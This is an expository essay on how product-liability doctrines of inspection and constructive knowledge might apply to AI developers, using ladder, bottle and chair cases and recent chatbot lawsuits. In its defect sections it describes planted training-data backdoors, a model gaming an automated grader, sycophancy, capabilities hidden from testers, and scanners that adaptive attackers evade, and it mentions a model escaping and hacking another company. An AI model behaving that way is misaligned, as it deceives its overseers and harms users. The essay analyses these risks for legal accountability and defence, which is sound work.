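# What an AI developer should be presumed to know about defects inside its models

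## What does it mean to presume that a manufacturer knew of a defect?

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm the product causes. Some of its rules depend on what the maker knew. A firm can stay ignorant by not looking, so courts also ask what it would have known had it looked properly. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Manufacturer and lessor; duty to inspect; imputed knowledge* (instruction 13-1413), one of the standard explanations of the law that judges there read to juries, requires a manufacturer to use ordinary care to inspect its product for conditions that will expose people to injury. The manufacturer "is charged with knowledge of that which a reasonable inspection would disclose."

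The rule is decades old, but it is now relevant to AI developers, meaning the organisations that train models (or substantially retrain them) and then release or use them. Researchers have begun to build tools that examine a model's internal workings and can reveal some faults that ordinary testing misses. If such a fault hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether the developer should have looked for it.

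Actual knowledge is what a person, or the relevant people in a firm, in fact knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. If a ladder maker's inspector sees a crack in a rung and ships the ladder anyway, the firm has actual knowledge. If nobody at the firm ever looks at the rungs, and a look would have shown the crack, the firm has constructive knowledge and cannot defend itself by proving that nobody noticed. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Duty of the supplier* (2025) covers both kinds of knowledge. A supplier who, after the sale, "later learns, or in the exercise of ordinary care should know" of a risk must use ordinary care to avoid it.

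The law does not hold everyone to this duty. Under the same instruction's commentary, a person who lends out a product for free, with no business purpose, has no duty to inspect it and must warn only of risks he or she actually knows about. According to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Uniform Jury Instructions — Civil*, a retailer ordinarily need not inspect goods someone else made unless it already knows something that would lead a prudent person to check. Manufacturers have the heaviest duty, though it has limits. The drafters declined to say how minute an inspection must be, except that it varies with the circumstances and the danger, and courts have had to work out the rest case by case. The judge also gives instruction 13-1413 only if there is competent evidence that the failure to inspect led to the injury.

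Constructive knowledge covers technical understanding as well as the state of a particular product. The commentary to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Particular duties of the manufacturer* (2025) treats a manufacturer as having at least the technical knowledge that other responsible manufacturers have. So the ladder maker may have to answer for not knowing that this rung had a crack, or that its alloy turns brittle in the cold. For an AI developer, the corresponding facts would be that this model has a hidden flaw, that models trained in this way tend to acquire such flaws, and that a method exists for finding them. A developer that ought to have known of a workable method will struggle to argue that a reasonable inspection would have left it out, so presumed knowledge of the method often leads to presumed knowledge of the flaw.

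### Three meanings of "presumed to know"

A presumption is a conclusion that a court must or may draw from other facts. New Mexico's drafters left the word out of a neighbouring instruction, on drawing inferences from a flawed product, because they thought it would confuse the average juror. A proposal that the law should presume a manufacturer knew of a defect could mean any of three things.

It could mean a rule of law that applies whatever the manufacturer actually knew. Under article 2545 of Louisiana's Civil Code, in FindLaw's *Liability of seller who knows of the defect; presumption of knowledge*, a seller "is deemed to know" of a redhibitory defect (roughly, a hidden fault serious enough to let the buyer undo the sale) whenever the seller manufactured the thing. The Louisiana Legislature's *Liability of seller who knew not of the defect* requires a seller who did not know only to fix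 the fault or, failing that, to return the price with interest and certain expenses. A seller who knew also owes damages and attorney fees. On the wording of article 2545, a manufacturer always bears this heavier liability, even if it inspected with great care and found nothing, so its "knowledge" is a legal fiction.

New Mexico's jury instruction is final in a narrower way. The manufacturer can use expert testimony to dispute what a reasonable inspection would have disclosed. But if the jury decides that question against it, evidence that it did not actually know of the defect does not help.

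A second possibility is a rebuttable presumption, which moves some of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. How much depends on the court. The North Dakota Courts' *Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* requires the party opposing a presumption to prove that the presumed fact is more likely false than true. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Presumptions in civil cases generally* requires that party only to produce some evidence against the presumption, and the burden of persuading the jury does not move. If a developer were presumed to have known of a flaw and the evidence on that point were evenly balanced, the developer would lose the point in North Dakota, but the injured person would lose it in New Mexico.

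The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product, also relies on rebuttable presumptions. These concern whether the product was defective or whether the defect caused the damage, not the manufacturer's state of mind. A court may have to presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

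The third meaning is an inference from missing evidence. Under New Mexico's instruction 13-1651, if a party has lost, destroyed or altered evidence in its control without a reasonable explanation, jurors "may, but are not required to," conclude that the evidence would have been unfavourable to that party. Before giving the instruction, judges consider factors such as whether the loss was intentional and whether a lawsuit was reasonably possible at the time. If a developer examined a model before release and then deleted the results, a jury could infer that the results showed the flaw, and that inference can support a finding that the developer actually knew of it. European law is stricter. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, the court must presume that the product was defective, and the defendant then has to rebut that presumption.

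Under a final rule like Louisiana's, a developer's inspections would have no bearing on what the law treats it as knowing. Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer with good records of a serious inspection could win. The inference affects neither a firm that keeps its records nor one that never made any, which is a problem if the aim is to get developers to inspect their models.

### When the maker's knowledge matters

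Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Choi (2024) explains that the injured person must prove it more likely than not that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A firm's knowledge helps determine whether it breached its duty, because the care it should take depends on the dangers it knew of or should have known of.

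Under strict liability, a supplier is liable for an unreasonable risk of injury "even though all possible care has been used" (New Mexico Supreme Court, *Strict products liability; care not an issue*, 2025). Writing for the same court in *Brooks v. Beech Aircraft Corp*, Ransom (1995) collected the reasons for this rule. Manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and it seems fairer for them to bear it than for an unsuspecting customer to. The rule also lets an injured person sue the retailer when the manufacturer is insolvent or out of reach. The reason most relevant to AI is that negligence is often likely but hard to prove, since the evidence lies inside the manufacturer's business.

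Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds, and the maker's knowledge matters differently in each. One kind, a manufacturing defect, is a departure from the maker's own plan. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Under strict liability, the bottler pays whether or not it could have found the fracture. Its knowledge matters only if the claim is in negligence, which is where instruction 13-1413 mainly applies.

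A product has a design defect when it matches its plan but the plan itself is unreasonably dangerous. *Brooks* was a design-defect case. Thomas Brooks died in 1988 when his 1968 light aircraft crashed. It had lap belts but no shoulder harnesses, which no regulation or industry standard required in 1968. An expert testified that Beech, the manufacturer, had developed a workable harness by 1951. The court allowed Brooks's widow to sue in both negligence and strict liability. Beech had objected that strict liability would judge an old aircraft by the safety standards of a later generation. AI developers are likely to raise the same objection.

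Sharkey reports that most American courts now decide design cases by weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which brings back something close to negligence. Courts that do this must decide whether to count a risk that nobody had yet discovered. In New Mexico, the answer depends on the type of claim. In negligence, the manufacturer is liable only for risks that were "knowable" when it made and sold the product. In strict liability, jurors ask whether a reasonably prudent person "having full knowledge of the risk" would have found it acceptable, so it doesn't matter whether the actual manufacturer knew of the risk.

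A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that is not obvious. Knowledge matters most for this kind of defect because a firm cannot warn of something it has no means of discovering. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, a supplier in a negligence case has no duty to warn of a risk it did not know about unless ordinary care would have revealed it. The strict liability half of the instruction has no such exception, although Sharkey notes that most courts apply a reasonableness test to warnings generally.

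Europe's product liability directive holds manufacturers strictly liable for all defective products, with an exception based on knowledge. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What that manufacturer itself knew, or tried to find out, makes no difference.

In the United States, an unsettled first question is whether an AI model is a product at all. Sharkey argues that courts should treat it as one because of the scale of harm it can do. Choi is less sure, because teams of people continue to manage and service these systems after release. If a court decided that a model is not a product, strict product liability would not apply, but negligence law still would, including constructive knowledge.

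### What there is to inspect

A ladder maker inspects rungs. What an AI developer would inspect takes more explaining. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers together with a procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The numbers are the weights, and a large model has many billions. When a user types a question, the software converts the text into numbers and passes them through layer after layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. With inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, a typical unit computes

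*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*),

where *b* is one more learned number and *f* may be as simple as "replace anything below zero with zero". The result, *a*, is an activation. Once training is over the weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every input.

A model's weights start as random numbers, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them. The program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the weights accordingly, then repeats the process on more text an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again to favour the kinds of answer the developer wants.

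Developers write the training program and choose the data, the model's structure and the goals that training rewards. Choi describes the choices of structure and settings as the product of "guesswork and empirical study". But developers do not write the rule that produces a given answer. In a bank's ordinary software, a line of code might reject loan applicants under eighteen, and an auditor could find and read that line. A trained model could reject the same applicants without any such line, because its behaviour results from the combined arithmetic of a great many weights. An internal defect is a harmful disposition or flaw that the weights encode in this way and that ordinary use and testing may not reveal.

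The usual way to look for faults is behavioural testing, in which testers send a model prompts and judge the replies without examining its internal workings. This catches many faults, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Language models process text as short pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences just ten tokens long. So testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in ten million, and its developer tests it on a million prompts typical of real use. The developer has about a one in ten chance of seeing the failure. If the public then sends the model a hundred million prompts a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day. A flaw is even harder to catch if its trigger is so odd that no tester would think to type it.

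Internal inspection examines a model's weights and activations using interpretability, a family of methods for working out what a model represents and computes. An inspector might, for instance, search the activations for a pattern that appears whenever the model handles a certain idea, then check whether it also appears where it shouldn't. In principle, this could expose a harmful disposition without anyone finding the prompt that triggers it, much as holding a glass bottle up to the light can reveal a crack without filling the bottle to see whether it bursts. But a bottler knows what a crack looks like. An AI developer has every weight and can record every activation, but these numbers don't come labeled with what they represent.

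"Reasonable inspection" is hard to apply to a model. Choi argues that a court would expect a developer to know the techniques in common use, and would not excuse it merely for following industry practice if the whole industry was careless. He also thinks a court would not expect it to adopt cutting-edge research, especially research not yet well established in practice. Inspecting a model's internals falls somewhere between common techniques and cutting-edge research. A flaw may be present in the weights at release but not show up in any test the developer runs, and researchers may still be developing the only tools that could find it.

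## What counts as a defect inside an AI model?

In product liability law, a product is defective only by comparison with the maker's own plan, what users reasonably expect, or a safer version that the maker could have built. An engineer might use the word more broadly, for any harmful disposition in a model's weights. A ladder with a cracked rung fails all three legal comparisons, but an AI model with a flaw often fails one and passes another, so the choice of comparison matters.

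### Four candidates

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a contractor preparing training data for a coding assistant slips in a few hundred examples that pair an odd string of characters with insecure code. The finished assistant writes insecure code when somebody who knows the string types it in, and sound code otherwise.

A model has a hidden objective when training has given it a goal that its developer did not choose and that its answers do not reveal. For example, a model that summarises medical trials for doctors might be trained with an automatic grader that gives high marks to summaries that sound certain. If the model learns to produce whatever earns high marks rather than what is accurate, it would report trials faithfully wherever a grader could check them and leave out awkward results elsewhere.

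Sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a learned trait. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites research on users' preference for sycophantic answers, so a developer that trains a model on users' ratings may be rewarding flattery without meaning to. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs in twelve coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame a sycophantic design.

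A concealed capability is something a model can do but does not do when testers ask. Suppose a model does badly on tests of its ability to break into computer networks, so its developer releases it with light safeguards. A few weeks later, a user finds that a little extra training brings out expert-level skill.

Researchers have planted flaws like these in models to see whether investigators can find them. Whether a court would call them defects depends on the standard it uses.

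| Flaw | Developer's specification | Users' expectations | A safer feasible design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Clear departure | Clear departure, once someone uses the trigger | The same model trained on clean data |
| Hidden objective | Departs from the intended behaviour, though training went to plan | Departure, but users may never notice | Hard to name in advance |
| Sycophancy | Depends on what the developer chose to reward | Mixed, since many users like it | Less weight on users' approval |
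| Concealed capability | Often no departure, if the specification does not cover the skill | No departure for the user who wanted the skill | Removing the skill, or restricting access to it |

### Expectations and alternative designs

Users' expectations are an unreliable standard for defects in AI models. Under the 1965 *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law that courts need not follow, the test was whether an ordinary consumer would consider a product unreasonably dangerous. As Sharkey recounts, the 1998 version kept that test only for manufacturing defects, although some states still use it for designs. Ramakrishnan points out that the test can give perverse results when a product hurts someone other than its user. For example, if a criminal uses a model's concealed hacking skill to attack a hospital, the model did what its user expected.

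Under California's risk-benefit test, as stated in a jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. The test works reasonably well for sycophancy. A plaintiff can point to a training process that gives less weight to users' approval as the safer design, or can challenge the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, if it puts too much weight on pleasing people.

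A hidden objective is harder to classify as a product defect. Ramakrishnan observes that training produces weights that are "discovered rather than designed". He thinks asking jurors about an alternative design would confuse them when the real complaint is that the developer tested too little and released a model with a latent propensity to misbehave. He quotes Sharkey's view that cleaning the data, choosing the settings and testing the model are all choices that a plaintiff can cite in a products claim. That is true, but the plaintiff still has to say which choice would have prevented the flaw. Retraining a large model to find out would cost far more than most injured people could pay, and the new model might have a different flaw. A plaintiff can more easily argue in negligence that the developer should have looked for the hidden objective before release.

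A concealed capability may not be a defect. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a very useful but easily misused model to a customer who is plainly unfit to have it. If no effective safeguard could have been built into the model, its design is not at fault. Courts rarely find a product defective when it has no safer alternative, unless it also has little social value. The developer may still have been careless in deciding who could use the model.

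### Poisoned data and failed training runs

A maker can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful, so an injured person would often prefer to classify an internal flaw as one. Ramakrishnan thinks this would probably fail for malfunctions such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide. Lawyers generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in how one item was made, not a flaw in a whole product line. Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so every copy has the flaw.

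Ramakrishnan's argument works for sycophancy, at least where the developer followed its training plan and the plan produced the trait. Poisoned data is a harder case for him. The law firm McCarter & English describes a manufacturing defect as a dangerous deviation from the product's specifications, and on that definition the number of affected items should not matter. A bottler that fills a month's output from one contaminated vat has departed from its recipe in every bottle. Ramakrishnan quotes, in a footnote, an account of manufacturing defects in self-driving cars that includes contaminated materials and production errors. The contractor's malicious examples look a lot like contaminated materials. A training run corrupted by a faulty file that reverses the scores, so that the program rewards the answers it should discourage, looks like a production error.

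A bottler makes each bottle separately, but a developer trains a model once and then copies it. If the "item" is the copy, a damaged file is almost the only manufacturing defect a model can have. If the item is the set of weights that training produced, an error in the training run can also be a manufacturing defect, and it reaches every customer. The second reading seems better, because proving what went wrong inside the manufacturer's business is no easier when the mistake affects a million people.

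One way to classify a flaw is to ask whether it would recur if the developer repeated the training exactly as planned. If so, the plan is at fault. Otherwise, something departed from the plan. By this test, the coding assistant's backdoor is a manufacturing defect, because the developer never meant to include the contractor's examples. But if the developer had planned to train on whatever its software collected from the web, without screening it, then training on poisoned data from the web would have followed the plan, and the better claim would be that the plan was unreasonable.

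The test is harder to apply when a flaw arises by chance. Training starts from random weights, so a flaw might appear in one run out of five even though nobody made a mistake. Glassmaking also produces the occasional cracked bottle when everyone follows the process, and the law still treats that bottle as defective because the bottler intended a sound one. For the same reasoning to apply to a model, the developer would need an equally clear account of what it intended. Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, but only in general terms. If courts treated a specification that requires honesty as a blueprint, a hidden objective that leads to deception would be a manufacturing defect even when training went perfectly, and so would every other lapse from honesty. Developers would then have a reason to publish vaguer specifications. Courts would do better to reserve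 the manufacturing class for identifiable failures in production, such as poisoned data or a reversed score, and to judge the rest as design.

For some flaws, the natural complaint is that the developer didn't warn users. A developer that knows its model tends to agree with people could warn both users and businesses that build on the model. McCarter & English caution that the more general an AI system is, the harder it is to foresee its uses and write adequate warnings. A warning is also a poor answer to a backdoor, because users can do little with the information and it alerts attackers that there is a trigger to find.

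### Can anyone compare a model with its specification?

Lawyers at McCarter & English, writing for businesses facing such claims, doubt that a developer can check a model for manufacturing defects. They write that inspecting an AI system "against its design specifications is not feasible" because the system is complex and relies on probabilities, so developers have to judge it by the accuracy of its outputs. They suggest that unexpected misbehaviour might therefore count as a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. In a footnote, they acknowledge a May 2024 news report that Anthropic claimed progress in decoding its models.

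The firm is right that nobody can read a large model's weights and confirm that it will behave as intended in all circumstances. But looking for one kind of flaw is a much smaller job than verifying the whole model. A ladder maker likewise checks a rung for cracks without proving that it will survive every possible load.

The argument is also of limited help to a defendant. Being unable to inspect a model is not a defence to strict liability for a manufacturing defect. In a design case, the argument could hurt the defendant. The same lawyers ask whether a neural network's behaviour is so unknowable and uncontrollable that the network is unreasonably dangerous by design, at least for some uses. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide,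 OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed.

### Flaws that have not hurt anyone

Under the 1998 *Restatement*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a seller is liable for harm "caused by the defect". An internal feature that never affects a model's behaviour cannot cause harm, so it is not a legal defect, however alarming it looks. An inspector might find a pattern of activations that represents deception, which a model may well need in order to follow the plot of a spy novel. If removing the pattern would not change the model's response to any input, it cannot injure anybody. Finding a real flaw does not help a plaintiff either if the flaw had nothing to do with the injury. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice gains nothing by proving that the model also had a backdoor in its coding.

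A disposition can be a defect before it has affected behaviour. A backdoor is dangerous before anyone types the trigger, just as a ladder with a cracked rung is dangerous before anyone climbs it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker will learn the trigger and use it to sabotage a water company, causing $500 million in injuries and property damage. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. If the developer could have removed the backdoor for $1 million without making the model less useful, the risk was unreasonable on the day of release.

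People injured in the attack could not have sued before it happened, but the developer's duties may begin earlier. Sharkey notes that the 1998 *Restatement* recognises a duty to warn after sale when a seller knows, or reasonably should know, that its product poses a substantial risk of harm. A flaw can trigger that duty before it has hurt anyone.

### Is a model a product?

These categories apply in an American court only if the model, or the system containing it, is a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company, among others, after her son died by suicide. The company argued that its app, Character A.I., was a service. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that the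 app was a product to the extent that the mother's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She complained, among other things, that the app failed to check users' ages and that its characters had human mannerisms.

Ramakrishnan reads this ruling as holding that chatbots are products, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question "remained open". The court's wording supports a reading between the two, which leaves it unclear whether internal defects count as product defects. An age check is plainly part of an app, but sycophancy comes from the weights and reaches the user only as words. A court could group sycophancy with a chatbot's human mannerisms, which *Garcia* treated as a matter of design, or with the ideas the chatbot expresses. A backdoor that puts security holes in software should be easier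 to treat as a product defect, because the harm comes from what the code does when it runs.

The court also let the mother proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a defective component, because she alleged that the chatbot was built on Google's technology. Sharkey had already argued that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products, could be liable as component suppliers. The court refused to certify an appeal in *Garcia* in July 2025, as the National Law Review notes, and the parties settled before any ruling on the merits.

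Other courts have ruled on software more broadly. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In California in 2023, a federal court ruled that certain features of social media platforms can be products, while a state court ruled that the platforms are not. The state's trial courts still seem reluctant to treat platforms as products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to social media.

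The question is now before judges in several chatbot cases. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which include the sycophancy claims. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service, and it lists whether ChatGPT is a product among the unsettled issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a separate suit against OpenAI go ahead alongside the state cases, but his reasons concerned the overlap between the suits.

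Defendants are contesting whether product liability law applies to chatbots. In May Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts will have many chances to decide the question, since OpenAI alone faced more than twenty lawsuits by June 2026 (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026).

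Even if American courts all followed *Garcia*, product liability would not reach every defective model, because it covers only products that someone sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan lists situations outside its scope, including theft of a model from storage, free release of the weights with no commercial motive, and a developer's internal use of a model. He notes that an advanced model that one developer was using internally has already escaped and hacked into another company. People harmed in that way would have to sue in negligence.

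## When must a manufacturer inspect its product?

Someone who sues in negligence over a hidden flaw usually argues that the manufacturer should have looked for it. In the first half of the twentieth century, American courts worked out what that argument requires, in cases about wheels, ladders, chairs and bottles.

### A wheel, a rung and a chair leg

Donald MacPherson's Buick was moving at eight miles an hour when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and he was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. Nobody claimed that Buick knew of the flaw, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found it and that Buick had not done one.

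In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court, upheld the judgment for MacPherson. He reasoned that a car with weak wheels is almost certain to hurt someone, and that Buick knew people other than the dealer would use the car without testing it again. Buick therefore owed those people a duty of care even without a contract, and had to put the wheels it bought through "ordinary and simple tests". The amount of inspection required depends on the product and increases with the probability of danger. The dissenting judge pointed out that the same supplier had sent Buick 80,000 wheels, and none had previously turned out to be made of defective wood. Buick was liable despite that record, and a developer probably would be too, even if its earlier models had caused no trouble.

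The harder case is *Kalash v. Los Angeles Ladder Co*, which Preston (1934) decided for the California Supreme Court. John Kalash, a painter, fell thirty feet when a "brash", or brittle, rung of his extension ladder broke. The company made about 200,000 such ladders a year and had bought this rung in a carload of more than 100,000. It had specially tested fewer than a dozen rungs from that carload, hitting one or two with a ten-pound sledgehammer and hanging 800 pounds from another. After that it relied on its workmen to notice if a rung felt too light or sounded wrong under a hammer.

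Two experts testified that they would have rejected the rung, although an ordinary workman would not have spotted the problem. The company's lawyer then handed them some sample rungs. One expert called rung A unfit and rung C sound, and the other said the opposite. Both rungs later held 800 pounds, and rung A did not break until 936½ pounds.

Preston doubted that this evidence proved negligence, partly because neither side had shown whether ladder makers normally used such experts. But the court left that question open and reversed the verdict because the jury instructions were confusing and some made the company liable even if it had not been careless. Three of the seven judges dissented. Writing for them, Langdon thought the jury could find from the evidence that workmen could not reliably detect brittle wood by observation, but that an expert could with a reasonable, practicable test.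 American courts have since held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their field. This supports Langdon's position, though a duty to know about brittle oak is different from a duty to have an expert check every rung.

Eight years later the same court had an easier case. A metal chair in a beauty parlour collapsed under a woman because one leg had an old crack, discoloured by the acid baths used in plating. The manufacturer, Virtue Brothers, bought rough castings from another firm, then polished and plated them. Its workers were supposed to report any defect they happened to notice, but nobody told them to look for one. In *Sheward v. Virtue*, Shenk (1942) upheld the verdict against the company. The findings he attributed to the jury supply the elements of a claim for negligent failure to inspect:

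1. The defect existed while the product was in the manufacturer's hands.
2. A reasonable inspection would have revealed it.
3. The manufacturer failed to make that inspection.
4. The failure caused the injury.

### Applying the elements to a model

It is often easier to prove that a model had a flaw at release than that a bottle did. In *Trust v. Arden Farms Co*, McComb (1958) rejected a woman's claim over a milk bottle that broke in her kitchen three days after delivery, because one of her children might have knocked it in the refrigerator. A model's weights are not damaged by handling, and if the developer keeps a copy of what it released, an expert can compare that copy, number by number, with the model that caused the harm. The comparison matters most when other people can alter the model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a developer's liability should shrink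 when somebody downstream removes the model's safeguards.

Good behaviour after the sale is weaker evidence that a model was sold without defects than that a machine was. *American Radiator & Standard Sanitary Corp. v. Fix* (Sanborn 1952) concerned a water heater that exploded because its safety valve had not shut off the gas. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that the injured man must lose if the valve had ever worked properly after installation. That instruction makes sense for a valve whose setting doesn't change unless somebody tampers with it. But months of good behaviour are little evidence that a model had no backdoor from the start, because the trigger may not have come up.

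It is harder to decide whether a reasonable inspection would have revealed the flaw. New Jersey Courts' *5.40L Negligence* (1986), a model jury instruction, extends the duty to "hidden but discoverable defects". Jurors weigh the difficulty of finding a defect against the danger it poses, and a manufacturer need not use "extraordinary methods". The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024) also has jurors weigh the harm a manufacturer knew or should have known about against the burden of preventing it.

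A chair leg is easy to inspect, since a look takes seconds and anyone can recognise a crack. Some behavioural testing is nearly as simple. A developer that sells a medical chatbot without ever asking it about drug overdoses has skipped an obvious check. Inspecting a model's internals takes specialists, who may disagree about what they see, as in the dispute over Kalash's rung.

Each of Kalash's experts also condemned a rung that then held the standard load. Such false alarms don't necessarily make an inspection unreasonable. A ladder maker can throw away a few good rungs for very little money. A developer that scrapped a sound model would lose the cost of training it, so it could reasonably want a way to check an alarm before acting on it.

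Developers can spread the cost of inspection more easily than ladder makers can. Having an expert examine every rung of 200,000 ladders would take millions of examinations a year, but a single inspection of a model's weights covers every copy. If that inspection costs $2 million and the model has 20 million users, it costs ten cents a user. In *Smith v. Peerless Glass Co*, Crouch (1932) agreed that a glassmaker could not practicably put every soda bottle through the most reliable optical test. A developer cannot use the number of copies as an excuse, as courts have allowed other manufacturers to do, though it can still argue that inspecting even one large model is too difficult.

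A glassmaker lost a lawsuit after one of its bottles burst and blinded a young woman in one eye. The jury could find that small ridges in the glass had made it crack on contact with cold. The company had examined six bottles in every 2,880, but only to check a different part of the process. It had skipped the customary test for ridges, which was to dip bottles in hot water and then in cold. Similarly, a developer may have tried a million ordinary prompts without ever looking for a backdoor.

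An inspection can also be too quick to be adequate. In *Saporito v. Purex Corp., Ltd*, Gibson (1953) described a visual check of bleach bottles at 96 a minute, or about six-tenths of a second each. He held that the trial court could find this inadequate when damaged bottles might explode. A developer that runs a serious inspection should also keep a record of it for each version of a model. In the water heater case, witnesses described a rigid inspection system but could not be sure that the heater in question had been through it. The court held that the jury could conclude the valve had not been properly inspected.

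Finally, the failure to inspect must have caused the injury. McComb quoted an earlier decision that a dairy is not responsible for defects that no reasonable, practicable inspection could find. Experts in such cases could often suggest further tests, but the injured person also had to show that those tests were practical and would have found the defect. A worker who saw the crack in the chair leg would have thrown the leg away. With a model, though, an injured person may have to show that the inspection would have flagged the flaw and that the developer would have understood the result well enough to fix the model or hold it back.

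### If nobody else inspects

Virtue Brothers argued that a jury could not find it negligent without evidence that other chair makers tested for cracks. Shenk replied that even if none of them did, their carelessness would not excuse the company's. (*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without radios, is the best-known statement of this idea.) He read *Kalash* and similar cases as allowing evidence of industry practice but not always requiring it. He wrote that such evidence may be relevant where the circumstances "do not otherwise disclose the fact of negligence".

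Evidence of industry practice therefore tends to help the injured person more than the manufacturer. Skipping a common test counted against both the glassmaker and the bleach company. Under New Jersey's jury instruction, jurors may find a breach if a manufacturer ignored an industry safety practice, but following the practice does not by itself clear the manufacturer.

A developer is not necessarily negligent for omitting an internal inspection that nobody else performs. Shenk was writing about a company that had not applied "any standard of reasonable inspection" or other simple test that would have revealed the defect. Jurors can judge for themselves whether somebody should have looked at a chair leg, but they lack that intuition about a language model's activations, so what other developers do is likely to matter much more. If several of them routinely scan their models for a certain flaw,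 a developer that doesn't will have trouble arguing that the scan is extraordinary. If none do, the injured person will need an expert to explain why a careful developer would have done it anyway.

### Building on someone else's model

Many companies sell products built on a model that another developer trained. Buick similarly bought its wheels from another manufacturer, and Cardozo held that the supplier's good reputation did not excuse Buick from inspecting them, because Buick was responsible for the finished car. He contrasted Buick with an employer that had bought a tool for a worker to use. The employer could rely on the toolmaker because it was not in the business of making tools. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a medical chatbot built on another developer's model should test the model, while a law firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters could generally rely on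 its supplier.

According to the South Carolina Bar's *§ 32-27 Products Liability* (2016), a manufacturer must run whatever tests on a part it buys that a reasonably careful manufacturer "in his business" would recognise as necessary. A company that builds on a model may therefore have a lesser duty to test it than the developer that trained it. The case of the exploding soda bottle illustrates this. The young woman had also sued the bottler, and Crouch held that the bottler had its own duty to inspect but that nobody had proved it negligent. The bottler had bought the bottles under a guarantee that they would withstand 90 pounds per square inch, and it filled them to only 35. It pressure-tested one or two in each gross and examined every bottle under a strong light. There was no evidence that bottlers used the hot-and-cold test or that this one knew anything about ridged glass.

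What a company can check depends on its access to the model. A company that downloads a model's published weights can inspect the model internally without damaging it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that companies do not necessarily screen such models before using them. The paper's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious", so a company that rejected every model with either label would have rejected all 22.

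Other scanners do better, at least on simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still flag none about one time in eighteen. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested, using only the weights of small models. Against an attacker who knew how the method worked, it found no part of the trigger in any of 16 cases.

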